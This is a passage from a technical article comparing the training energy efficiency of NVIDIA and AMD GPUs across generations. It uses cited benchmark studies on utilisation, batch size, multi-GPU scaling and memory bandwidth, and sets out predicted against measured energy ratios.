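| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD v1) | 0.537 | 0.171 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The A100's advantage was smallest on SST-2, which had the shortest texts, and largest on SQuAD, which had the longest. After padding, their batches averaged 40 and 336 tokens per example, respectively. Longer texts give the GPU more arithmetic to do at each step, so this pattern would fit if the A100 needs large pieces of work to reach its full speed. The tasks also differ in other ways, including batch size, so text length may not be the only cause.

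Training from scratch was only 1.3 times as fast on the A100s, possibly because the four GPUs had to exchange results after every step. Text length does not explain the small speedup, because the sequences were longer than those of SST-2 and each GPU processed twice as many at a time.

The energy ratio varied from 1.6 to 3.1 even with the same model and the same pair of GPUs. A single published ratio for two GPUs, even if carefully measured, may therefore be a poor guide for another job.

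### From the P100 to the V100

Some of the earliest careful comparisons were made when tensor cores were introduced. In *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained six models on NVIDIA's P100, V100 and Titan X (a consumer card from the same generation as the P100) and on AMD's Radeon VII. They read each GPU's sensor every two milliseconds and divided power by speed to get the energy per training example.

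The P100 and V100 in the study were plug-in cards, both rated at 250 watts. Based on the data sheets, training energy should therefore be inversely proportional to peak speed. The V100's peak was 1.5 times the P100's in 32-bit arithmetic. With mixed precision on its tensor cores, the V100's peak was about 12 times the P100's 32-bit figure.

The table shows the P100's energy use per example divided by the V100's. The P100 has no tensor cores, so the mixed-precision column reflects a change of number format as well as a change of chip.

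| Model | V100 in 32-bit | V100 in mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 1.4× | 3.0× |
| VGG16 (images) | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Transformer (translation) | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| LSTM (text) | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 1.2× | 1.4× |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the prediction of 1.5 was fairly close. With tensor cores, the V100 fell far short of 12, reaching only about 9% of the tensor cores' peak speed on ResNet-50 and 4% on the Transformer. Mixed precision leaves some of the training work in 32-bit arithmetic, and Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this work and the limited memory bandwidth limited the chip's speed.

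The V100's largest reported energy advantage over any other GPU is 5.2 times, but the paper's results include a larger one. On VGG16 with the larger batch size, the Titan X used 2.78 joules per image and the V100 used 0.45, a ratio of 6.2. Both ratios are between a data-centre chip using tensor cores and a consumer card that has none. Replacing a P100 with a V100 reduced energy use by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.

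Data sheets can be a poor guide to the relative energy use of GPUs from different manufacturers. AMD's Radeon VII had almost the same peak 32-bit performance per watt as the Titan X, and the two cards used nearly equal energy on ResNet-50 with the smaller batch size. On the LSTM with the same batch size, the Radeon drew only half as much power as the Titan X but was more than four times slower, so it used about twice as much energy per example. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the slower speed largely to AMD's less developed software.

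All of these figures are for training on a fixed number of examples rather than to a fixed final accuracy. They also leave out the rest of the server, which probably understates the V100's advantage.

### Eight cards from five generations

*Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer span of hardware. It reports wall-meter measurements from training a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on eight NVIDIA cards released between 2015 and 2023. The cards are for desktop computers and small servers, unlike the data-centre GPUs in the earlier tables.

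The researchers measured images per joule for the whole server. They skipped the first ten minutes of training and averaged over at least 15 minutes of the first pass through the data. For each card, they chose the batch size and power limit that gave the best result. This is a fair way to compare what each card can do, but the runs were not identical, and none continued until the model reached a set accuracy.

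Energy efficiency rose about fivefold from the Pascal generation of 2016–17 to the Turing generation of 2018–19, then roughly doubled with the two newest generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. A recent card therefore needs about a tenth as much energy as a Pascal card to process the same images.

Part of this gain depends on software features that the older cards lack or cannot use well:

| Generation | Cards tested | Mixed precision | Compilation | Flash attention |
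|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | GTX Titan X | Halves the speed | No | No |
| Pascal | Titan X, Quadro P5000, GTX 1080 Ti | Halves the speed | No | No |
| Turing | RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 2070 SUPER | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ampere | RTX A6000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ada Lovelace | RTX 5000 Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compilation translates the model into faster code for each GPU. Flash attention is a way of computing the attention step, in which a transformer relates the parts of its input to one another. López-Rauhut and colleagues used every feature that helped on each card, so the Pascal cards ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the Turing cards in mixed precision.

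The study did not separate the gains from hardware and software, but its tests on the RTX A6000 allow a rough estimate. On that card, mixed precision alone made training 2.9 times as efficient, and compilation alone raised efficiency by about 8%. If the Turing cards benefited as much, these two features would account for a factor of about three in the fivefold gain over Pascal, and other hardware differences would account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

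Flash attention became available with the step from Turing to Ampere. Mixed precision and compilation made the A6000 a little over three times as efficient, and all the features together made it about four times as efficient. Flash attention would then account for a factor of roughly 1.25 in the twofold gain, again leaving a factor of about 1.6 for everything else. These estimates assume that the features help different cards equally and that their effects multiply, but López-Rauhut and colleagues tested neither assumption.

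Hardware and software are also harder to separate than they appear in the numbers. Mixed precision is a software setting, but it is fast on Turing cards because they have tensor cores, which Pascal cards lack. A software update could not give a Pascal card the missing factor of three. Someone who bought a Turing card but kept training in 32-bit arithmetic would have missed most of the benefit.

### B200 and B300

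NVIDIA's B300 is a later version of the B200 with more memory and a rated power of 1,100 watts instead of 1,000. The two have about the same peak speed for dense 16-bit math, so going by the data sheets, the B300 should use 10% more energy for 16-bit training.

Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, trained two image classifiers on servers with eight GPUs of each type at the University of Chicago's computing centre. They generated the input images in GPU memory so that slow disks or processors could not hold up the GPUs. They measured each result over 50 training steps after a warm-up and read the power of one of the eight GPUs. The energy per image is that power divided by one GPU's share of the eight GPUs' combined speed.

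| Model | GPU | Images per second, eight GPUs | Power per GPU (W) | Energy per image (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | B200 | 9,100 | 930 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | B300 | 10,600 | 1,010 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | B200 | 20,300 | 580 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | B300 | 6,800 | 510 | 0.60 |

On ViT-Large, a vision transformer, the B300 was 16% faster and used about 7% less energy per image. On ResNet-50, it was three times slower and used 2.6 times as much energy.

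The power readings help explain the poor result. A GPU that is slow because its arithmetic units are fully occupied draws close to its rated power, as both chips did on ViT-Large. On ResNet-50, the B300 drew only 46% of its rated power, which suggests that it was often idle. ResNet-50 consists of many small operations, each of which the GPU runs as a separate small program called a kernel. ViT-Large uses fewer and larger multiplications.

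Zand and colleagues consider two explanations. The server's processor may take too long to start each kernel, or NVIDIA's library may not yet contain good kernels for this type of operation on the B300. They lean towards the second but say they don't have enough data to rule out the first. Recording the whole sequence of kernels in advance and replaying it would remove almost all of the starting delay. If the B300 were still slow after that, the kernels themselves would probably be the cause.

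In either case, the chip's hardware is probably not a permanent limit. Better software could remove much of the difference, so the result applies to the B300 with 2026 software.

Small kernels also seem to matter in some transformers. When Zand and colleagues trained Pangu-Weather, a three-dimensional vision transformer for weather forecasting, eight B200s processed 8.3 examples per second and eight B300s processed only 1.0. They did not report power for these runs, but the B300s would have needed to draw about an eighth of the B200s' power to use the same energy. With four GPUs and a slightly larger batch, the gap shrank to 4.5 against 1.7 examples per second.

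The B300's advantage on ViT-Large is less certain than its disadvantage on ResNet-50. Each training figure comes from a single run, and spot checks showed variation of 2–4%. The two B200 servers also differed when running the trained ViT-Large. One was 14% faster than the other, which reduced the B300's lead from 21% to 6%. There is no evidence of this difference in training, but a similar one there would remove the B300's 7% energy saving. An error of this size could not reverse the ResNet-50 result.

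These experiments do not test the predicted 1.6-fold improvement in training efficiency from the H100 to the B200. Zand and colleagues compared the B200 with the older A100 on one training job, a model that generates possible shapes of a protein. The B200 was only 1.4 times as fast. Its rated power is 2.5 times the A100's, so it would save energy on this job only if it drew much less than its rated power. The B300 took more than three times as long as the A100.

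### Predicted and measured ratios

The final table divides the older GPU's energy by the newer one's, so a ratio above one means the newer GPU used less energy. Most predictions are based on peak throughput per watt of rated power. The BERT prediction instead uses the measured hours and rated power, as an online calculator would. For the desktop cards (the GTX 1080 Ti, RTX 2080 Ti and RTX A6000), the prediction applies Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year to the time between their release dates.

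The prediction was closest for the P100 and V100 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the newer chip did the same kind of work with somewhat more of the same units. It was furthest off where tensor cores had multiplied the peak speed, because the models could use little of that speed. The prediction did not always favour the newer chip, and was too low for BERT and for the step from Pascal to Turing.

| Older and newer GPU | Training job | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
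|---|---|---|---|
| P100 and V100 | ResNet-50, both in 32-bit | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| P100 and V100 | ResNet-50, V100 in mixed precision | 12 | 3.0 |
| P100 and V100 | Transformer, V100 in mixed precision | 12 | 1.9 |
| Pascal and Turing cards | Vision transformer | 1.7 | About 5 |
| Turing and Ampere cards | Vision transformer | 2.1 | About 2 |
| RTX 8000 and A100 | BERT from scratch | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| A100 and H100 | FourCastNet, 4 GPUs | 1.8 | 1.04 |
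| A100 and H100 | FourCastNet, 16 GPUs | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| B200 and B300 | ViT-Large | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| B200 and B300 | ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

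## Utilisation: how much of the GPU the job uses

In many of these comparisons, the newer GPU ran far below its peak speed. When a GPU does less work, its power draw falls by a smaller proportion, so each operation takes more energy. A GPU with a more efficient specification can lose its whole advantage this way.

### Fixed and variable power

A GPU draws static power whenever it is switched on. The rest of its power is dynamic, and comes from circuits switching as they calculate and move data. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) separated the two while 16 A100s trained Qwen 3 1.7B, a small language model. Each training step took 5.6 seconds and used 26,745 joules, of which 5,372 joules (20%) were static energy. That is about 60 watts of static power per GPU, out of a total of roughly 300.

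A GPU that does almost no useful arithmetic still draws much more than 60 watts. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner measured almost 3,000 single-GPU training runs across six types of GPU, three families of language models, three number formats and seven batch sizes. On every GPU, a straight line related power to MFU with an average error of 4–14%. Each GPU needed its own line, because one extra percentage point of MFU added 4.5 watts on the A100 but only 1.2 on AMD's MI210. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size cut the error to about 1%.

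The table gives their averages for the smallest and largest batches.

| GPU | Power, batch size 1 (W) | Power, batch size 128 (W) | MFU, batch size 1 | MFU, batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 189 | 307 | 0.4% | 28.1% |
| L40 | 200 | 315 | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| L4 | 63 | 70 | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 111 | 201 | 0.8% | 35.5% |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 97 | 169 | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| AMD MI210 | 72 | 148 | 1.2% | 44.3% |

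At batch size 1, every GPU had a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) below 1.3%, but five of the six still drew 49–64% as much power as at batch size 128. The L4, a small card rated at 72 watts, drew 90% as much, because it uses most of its power budget even when idle. Each useful operation therefore took roughly 20 to 45 times as much energy at batch size 1 as at batch size 128.

These results suggest a simple model of power, with a fixed part and a part proportional to MFU:

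power = fixed part + slope × MFU

Dividing power by the useful operations per second gives the energy per operation:

energy per operation = slope ÷ peak throughput + fixed part ÷ (peak throughput × MFU)

The first term does not depend on MFU, but the second doubles each time MFU halves, because the fixed power is spread over half as many operations.

A line through the two A100 averages starts at 187 watts at zero utilisation and rises by 4.26 watts per percentage point. The next table applies this line to the 10²²-operation job from the section on data sheets, using the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

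| MFU | Power (W) | Energy for the job (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 7,100 |
| 40% | 357 | 8,000 |
| 30% | 315 | 9,300 |
| 20% | 272 | 12,100 |
| 10% | 230 | 20,400 |
| 5% | 208 | 37,100 |

Halving MFU from 40% to 20% raises energy use by about half, and halving it again to 10% raises energy use by about 70%. If power were proportional to MFU, as *Hugging Carbon* assumed in its estimates, energy use would be the same in every row.

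The line is only a rough guide. The rows above 28% lie beyond the averages it is based on, and a single line fits worst at batch size 1, where the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory. The line agrees fairly well with the measurements by Wu and colleagues. Their A100s each performed 99 trillion operations per second, an MFU of 32%, and drew about 298 watts, compared with the 322 watts the line predicts.

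The fixed part is about three times the static power, so it includes more than what the chip draws when idle. Most of the difference probably comes from moving data. Even with one example in the batch, the GPU has to read and update every parameter, though it does little arithmetic with each one.

### When the newer GPU loses

Suppose a newer GPU has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and draws 330 watts plus 7.4 watts per percentage point of MFU. These power figures are illustrative. At 50% MFU, the chip draws 700 watts, the H100's rating, and the A100 line reaches 400 watts.

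| GPU | MFU | Useful operations per second (trillion) | Power (W) | Energy for the job (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 125 | 357 | 8,000 |
| Newer | 40% | 400 | 626 | 4,300 |
| Newer | 15.5% | 155 | 445 | 8,000 |
| Newer | 13% | 130 | 426 | 9,100 |

At equal MFU, the newer GPU uses 45% less energy than the older one. If the newer GPU's MFU drops to 15.5% while the older one's stays the same, both use the same amount of energy, although the newer GPU finishes the job about a fifth sooner. At 13%, the newer GPU is still slightly faster but uses 14% more energy. A job that spends most of its time waiting for data could easily have an MFU this low.

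Measured differences in MFU are usually smaller, but the newer chip does tend to have the lower MFU. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained the same language model on A100s and H100s, using the best way of dividing the work on each. The A100s reached an MFU of 59.7% and the H100s 40.8%. This makes each H100 about 2.2 times as fast as an A100, instead of the 3.2 times the data sheets suggest. If both chips drew their rated power, the H100's energy advantage would shrink from 1.8 times to about 1.24 times.

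Fernandez and colleagues attribute the lower MFU to computing speed improving faster than bandwidth. From the A100 to the H100, peak 16-bit speed more than tripled, while memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of the links between GPUs rose by about 50%. The H100s therefore finished their arithmetic sooner and spent a larger share of the time waiting for one another.

### What monitoring tools measure

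Most monitoring tools show a figure called "GPU utilisation", which is easy to confuse with MFU. NVIDIA's manual page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running on the GPU. A kernel that runs continuously on just one of the H100's 132 processing blocks therefore gives a reading of 100%, even if the other 131 are idle. The software company Trainy points out that a GPU can also show 100% while it only reads and writes memory and does no arithmetic.

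In the tests by Enskat and Wiesner, AMD's counter was even less informative than NVIDIA's. On the MI210, it read 100% at every batch size, including batch size 1, where MFU was 1.2%. NVIDIA's counter already read 40–55% at batch size 1 and levelled off near 90% well before MFU stopped rising. It doesn't measure useful work, but it is still useful for estimating power. On the A100, it predicted power better than MFU did, presumably because memory traffic uses power too.

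Low MFU is common even at NVIDIA. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% MFU over two weeks, below the healthy range of 35–50%. On the A100 line above, a run at 20% MFU uses 52% more energy than one at 40%.

In one case, the cause of low utilisation was a debugging option left on during the training of a robot-control model on 256 H100s. The option made the processors run extra checks every time the GPUs exchanged data, while the tensor cores sat idle. Removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold. At constant power, that would have cut the energy for the same training by 60%. The real saving was probably smaller, because busier GPUs draw more power.

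Reported MFU can also be wrong, because the training software may miscalculate how many operations the model requires. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, which seemed to place it among the most efficient on the cluster. The software had overestimated the size of some of the model's layers, and the corrected figure was 18%. To catch such errors, Pedersen and colleagues measure the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active and adjust it for the chip's clock speed. In tests with large numbers of matrix multiplications, this estimate was usually within a few percentage points of the true MFU.

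### Batch size

Increasing the batch size is often the easiest way to give a GPU more work at each step. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the image classifier ResNet-152 twice on a server with eight H100s, changing only the batch size. Both runs made 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

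| | Batch size 512 | Batch size 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 26.8 | 5.3 |
| Median power of the server (kW) | 4.68 | 6.26 |
| GPU utilisation counter | 36% | 77% |
| Energy (kWh) | 123 | 30 |

The larger batch raised power by a third but made training five times as fast, so energy use fell to a quarter. Idle power explains less than half of the saving. The server draws 1.86 kW when idle, which adds up to about 50 kWh over the longer run and 10 kWh over the shorter one. The energy used above this idle level also fell, from about 73 to 20 kWh, so a lightly used GPU wastes more than its idle power, as with the A100s.

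The small images probably exaggerate the effect, because each one requires little computation. The fourfold saving also compares runs with the same number of passes through the training data, not the same final accuracy, which Latif and colleagues do not report. The model trained with large batches may be less well trained, because training updates the model once per batch, and that run made about 2,600 updates compared with about 19,600 for the run with small batches.

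Huber and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy with ResNet-50. They increased the total batch by adding GPUs, keeping 256 images on each. After 100 passes through the data, ResNet-50's error rate stayed near 28% up to a total batch of 8,192 images, then rose to 42% at 65,536. FourCastNet was much more sensitive to batch size. Its forecast error began to rise slightly once the batch exceeded four examples, and rose faster above 64.

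Longer training can sometimes recover the lost accuracy, but it reduces the energy saving. If the larger batch on the H100 server needed 30% more computation, as ResNet-50 did in the early MLPerf round, it would use about 39 kWh instead of 30, still less than a third of the energy of the smaller batch. This is a like-for-like saving only if the extra training restores the accuracy.

Larger batches also stop saving energy at some point, even if accuracy holds up. In large training runs, each GPU processes its share of the batch in smaller pieces called microbatches. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* that microbatches above an optimal size made training less efficient. Oversized microbatches saturated the links between GPUs and made the work come in bursts, with higher peaks in power and temperature. Hot GPUs then slowed down to cool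 off.

### Small models on large GPUs

Some models are too small to fill a modern data-centre GPU at any reasonable batch size. The clearest comparison between GPU generations comes from inference rather than training. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared image generators on the H100 and B200 under the same limits on response time. The B200 used less energy in 18 of 21 comparisons. The H100 generally used less when the model fitted comfortably on one H100 and would have left much of a B200 unused, but even then the B200 used at most 4% more energy.

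Small jobs can share some data-centre GPUs through NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU feature (MIG), which divides a GPU into as many as seven slices, each running a separate job. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) reports that, on a GPU with a 250-watt limit, power rose as jobs filled the first four slices but barely changed as they filled the other three. Training one small model alone on such a GPU therefore uses most of the energy that a fully occupied GPU would use.

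*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) compared running jobs together on seven slices of a GPU with running them one after another on the whole GPU. For a mix of scientific programs and AI jobs, sharing cut total energy to an average of 63% of what the one-after-another runs used, because the jobs shared the static power and the GPU no longer sat idle between them. Some jobs were exceptions, including a small language-model training job that used more energy when it shared the GPU.

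Energy use also depends on how jobs share a GPU. *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* (2025) measured the energy needed to train a model for a fixed number of epochs. Letting several jobs use one GPU without coordination was less than half as efficient as using MIG or NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets kernels from different programs run side by side. The power meters had an uncertainty of 5%, far too small to explain this difference.

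### Spreading a run over more GPUs

A developer who wants a model sooner can use more GPUs, but the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. If the total batch stays the same, each GPU also processes fewer examples between exchanges. Huber and colleagues trained FourCastNet with a total batch of 64 on 16 A100s and then on 64 A100s, which reduced each GPU's share from four examples to one.

| | 16 A100s | 64 A100s |
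|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 41 | 16 |
| GPU-hours | 651 | 1,034 |
| Average power per GPU, with processors and memory (W) | 209 | 189 |
| Energy (kWh) | 136 | 195 |

Four times as many GPUs made training about 2.6 times as fast. GPU-hours rose by 59%, while power per GPU fell by only 10%, so the run used 43% more energy.

Keeping each GPU's share of the batch constant avoids part of the problem, but the exchanges still take longer as the cluster grows. Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with two examples per GPU. When the cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 H100s, each GPU's speed fell by 37% but its power draw fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more GPU energy.

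Dividing the work differently avoided most of this 50% penalty on a cluster of the same size. In the original set-up, each GPU stored only part of the model and had to collect the other parameters from across the whole cluster. Splitting the calculations within each layer among small groups of GPUs reduced the size of these exchanges. On 2,048 GPUs, this increased speed by 53% and power by only about 30 watts per GPU, which cuts energy per token by roughly 31%.

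*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) found a much smaller penalty for a larger model with well-tuned software. Going from 64 to 2,048 H100s lowered the MFU of Llama 3 70B in 8-bit arithmetic from 38.1% to 35.5%. The paper puts the increase in energy per token at 10%, but its MFU figures and its household-electricity equivalents for the two clusters both imply about 7%. It also estimates power instead of metering it. In 16-bit arithmetic, MFU fell only from 54.5% to 53.7%. The 8-bit run probably lost more MFU because its arithmetic finished sooner, leaving less time to overlap with the exchanges between GPUs.

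Llama 3 70B does far more arithmetic between data exchanges than the 7-billion-parameter model, and its total batch grew with the cluster, while FourCastNet's (in the table above) did not. The number of GPUs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much energy is wasted, since a small model with a fixed batch can waste more on 64 GPUs than a large one does on 2,000.

Faster GPUs have an advantage here because a developer with a deadline needs fewer of them. In the FourCastNet experiments, 16 H100s took 32 hours and used about 17% less energy than 32 A100s, which took 28 hours. The A100 run used a batch twice as large, so the comparison is not exact.

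### Why run time does not predict energy

Multiplying GPU-hours by one average power figure works only if jobs on the same GPU draw similar power. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model runs on A100s whose times were within 10% of each other differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU. Those runs included both training and running finished models, so the spread for training alone may well be smaller. Huber and colleagues' training runs on A100s varied by a factor of about 1.8 in power per GPU, including processors and memory.

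TokenJoule, the software that Karfakis and colleagues built, calculates energy from the work that each part of the chip does:

energy = sum of (amount of each activity × energy per unit of activity) + static power × time

On an A100, one 16-bit operation in a tensor core uses 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one byte from the GPU's main memory uses 105 picojoules, as much as 150 of those operations. At full speed, the tensor cores would therefore use about 218 watts and main memory about 214.

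A kernel's run time depends mainly on whichever part of the chip is slowest, while its energy depends on everything the chip does. If the tensor cores are the slowest part, the kernel takes the same time whether memory is nearly idle or running at half its bandwidth, but the memory traffic at half bandwidth adds about 107 watts. The same constants help explain why the A100 draws 189 watts at batch size 1, even though the required tensor-core arithmetic would need only about one watt at 0.4% MFU.

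Some of the hidden work is arithmetic on zeros. Tensor cores multiply blocks of fixed size, so software pads any partly filled block with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added only 2–3% to the operations on average for large matrices with suitable dimensions, but could add more than 50% for small ones. The padding uses energy but doesn't count towards MFU.

Speeding up a run can also reduce its energy use by a smaller percentage than its time. Wu and colleagues tested a method that splits each microbatch in two, so that one half can calculate while the other exchanges data. It shortened the training step on 16 A100s by 5% but cut energy by only 0.8%. Static energy fell with the time, but dynamic energy rose slightly because the method added memory traffic.

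Predictions based on counting the activity can be quite accurate. Without fitting its model to any measured training runs, TokenJoule predicted the energy of 43 single-GPU training runs with an average error of 4.4%, and of 27 runs on two to eight GPUs with an average error of 3.0%. Someone without such a model can run a short test on each GPU that records both energy and speed.

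## Memory capacity and bandwidth

A GPU's main memory affects training energy through its bandwidth, the number of bytes it can deliver per second, and its capacity, the number of bytes it can hold. The arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, so when bandwidth is too low they sit idle while the chip keeps drawing power. Too little capacity reduces the number of examples the GPU can process at once, and a model that does not fit needs extra arithmetic, storage elsewhere or more GPUs.

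### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the effect of bandwidth with the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

A kernel's "operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. If this number is lower than the GPU's peak arithmetic throughput divided by its memory bandwidth, memory limits the kernel's speed. Otherwise, the arithmetic units do.

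The H100 and H200 make a good natural experiment, because they have the same 16-bit peak (989 trillion operations per second) and the same rated power (700 watts). Two studies from a computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, compared an H100 with 94 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes per second with an H200 that has 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes per second. Their break points are:

H100: 989 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 412 operations per byte

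H200: 989 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 206 operations per byte

Some of the work in training falls above these points and some falls below. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. Reading both matrices and writing the result once moves 6n² bytes in 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication performs about n/3 operations per byte. The table gives the operations per byte for three matrix sizes and for adding two lists of numbers.

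| Work | Operations per byte | H100 limit (trillion operations per second) | H200 limit (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Multiplying matrices, 512 rows | 171 | 410 | 819 |
| Multiplying matrices, 1,024 rows | 341 | 819 | 989 |
| Multiplying matrices, 4,096 rows | 1,365 | 989 | 989 |

The H200 can be twice as fast on the additions and the smallest matrices, 21% faster on the middle size, and no faster on the largest. Over a whole training run, it should therefore be between 0% and 100% faster.

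### H100 against H200 at full power

Mayr and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Benchmarking*, trained four models on four-GPU servers of each type. They loaded the image models' inputs into GPU memory in advance so that slow storage could not affect the result. The table gives the speed per GPU at the full 700-watt limit. The last column gives the H100 power draw at which the two GPUs would use equal energy, assuming the H200 draws 700 watts.

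| Model | H100 | H200 | Speed ratio | H100 power for equal energy (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images per second) | 1,479 | 2,149 | 1.45 | 482 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 (images per second) | 43.3 | 57.3 | 1.32 | 529 |
| ViT-L (images per second) | 306 | 359 | 1.17 | 597 |
| Llama 3 8B (tokens per second) | 30,271 | 34,107 | 1.13 | 621 |

If both GPUs drew 700 watts, the H200 would use 31% less energy than the H100 on ResNet-50 and 11% less on Llama 3 8B. The real savings are probably smaller, at least for ResNet-50, because the H100 may not have drawn much more than 500 watts on that model. Raising its power limit from 500 to 700 watts made it only 1% faster.

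The speed ratios also give a rough estimate of how much of the H100's time goes to memory-limited work. If doubling the bandwidth halves that time and changes nothing else, the share was about 62% on ResNet-50, 49% on Stable Diffusion, 29% on ViT-L and 22% on Llama. The order makes sense, since ResNet-50 consists of many small operations and Llama mostly of large matrix multiplications.

But bandwidth may not explain the whole difference. Mayr and colleagues used the largest batch that ran reliably on each GPU, so the H200's extra capacity could have helped too. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-L with the same batch size, 256 images, on one GPU of each type. At full power, the H200 was still faster and used less energy per image, although differences between individual chips could explain part of this.

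The H100 in these tests also had unusually slow memory. The common 80 GB version has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). The same rough split of the H100's time implies that the H200's lead over that version would be about 20% on ResNet-50, instead of 45%, and about 5% on Llama, instead of 13%.

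Better memory does not guarantee a faster GPU either. AMD's MI300X has more memory capacity (192 GB) and bandwidth (5.3 terabytes per second) than the H200, but it was slower on all four models. Mayr and colleagues mainly blame AMD's less mature software.

### The power that memory draws

Faster memory needs more power. Ujeniya and colleagues tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s with a program that moves long lists of numbers and does very little arithmetic. Memory power levelled off near 125 watts on the H100 and 220 watts on the H200, which has faster memory. One H200 consistently drew about 10% more than the others.

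The H200's memory is more efficient per byte than the H100's. The whole H100 needed about 350 watts to reach full bandwidth, and the whole H200 needed about 550. Dividing these figures by each GPU's nominal bandwidth gives roughly 145 picojoules per byte for the H100 and 112 for the H200, or 23% less.

The H200's extra memory power becomes a disadvantage when the GPU is at its power limit. With its memory at full load, a 700-watt H200 has 480 watts left for everything else, compared with 575 on the H100. In a test dominated by large matrix multiplications, Ujeniya and colleagues found that the H100 was slightly faster at the same power limit, because the H200 had to lower its clock speed more. The difference in energy efficiency was small, but it matters more at lower power limits (covered in the section on power caps).

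Training may not use that much memory power. The memory in the two GPUs drew almost the same power when they trained ViT-L, so the 220 watts is best read as an upper limit for memory-heavy work rather than a fixed consequence of choosing an H200.

### What has to fit

A trained model can usually discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training has to keep most of these results, called activations, until the backward pass uses them to calculate how to adjust the parameters. *MONET* (2026) notes that some steps need very little of this information. For ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the backward pass needs only the sign of each result.

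Training also stores a gradient for each parameter (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error) and the optimizer's data, such as running averages of past gradients. In a common mixed-precision set-up, the parameters, gradients and optimizer data together take 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB for these, before counting activations. That exceeds the memory of one H100 and would leave only 13 GB free on an H200.

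*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on eight A100s, with a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, used 292.8 GB of memory in total. The parameters alone take about 16 GB at 16-bit precision. Holding 292.8 GB would need at least four 80 GB GPUs, three H200s or two B200s.

Memory capacity can limit efficiency even when the model fits. On AMD's MI250, Go and colleagues found that training generally became more efficient as they increased the microbatch, and that memory ran out before heat became a problem. On NVIDIA's GPUs, oversized microbatches made training less efficient, so extra memory helps only until the most efficient microbatch fits.

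### Recomputing activations

The usual way to save memory is to discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass. In the Llama 3 8B example, this reduced total memory from 292.8 to 193.1 GB.

A normal training step takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes as much as two. Recomputing all the activations adds a fourth forward pass, which increases the arithmetic by 33%.

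Toktassyn and Park (2026), in *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, measured energy use while fine-tuning two small image classifiers. They used an RTX 2060 SUPER, a consumer card, and restricted it to 2 GB of memory. Recomputing every layer raised energy use by 17–44%, a range that includes the theoretical 33%. The measurement is fairly rough because they estimated each step's energy from only two power readings, one at its start and one at its end.

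A developer who is only slightly short of memory can recompute less, which adds less to energy use. Toktassyn and Park also tested a method that starts recomputing only when memory use passes half the budget. For full fine-tuning of the classifier ViT-Small, this partial method cut peak memory from 1,944 to 1,110 mebibytes, while recomputing everything cut it to 414. Across their tests, the partial method added 9–30% to energy use. On TinyViT, whose first layers use much more memory than the rest, it either ran out of memory or used more power than recomputing everything.

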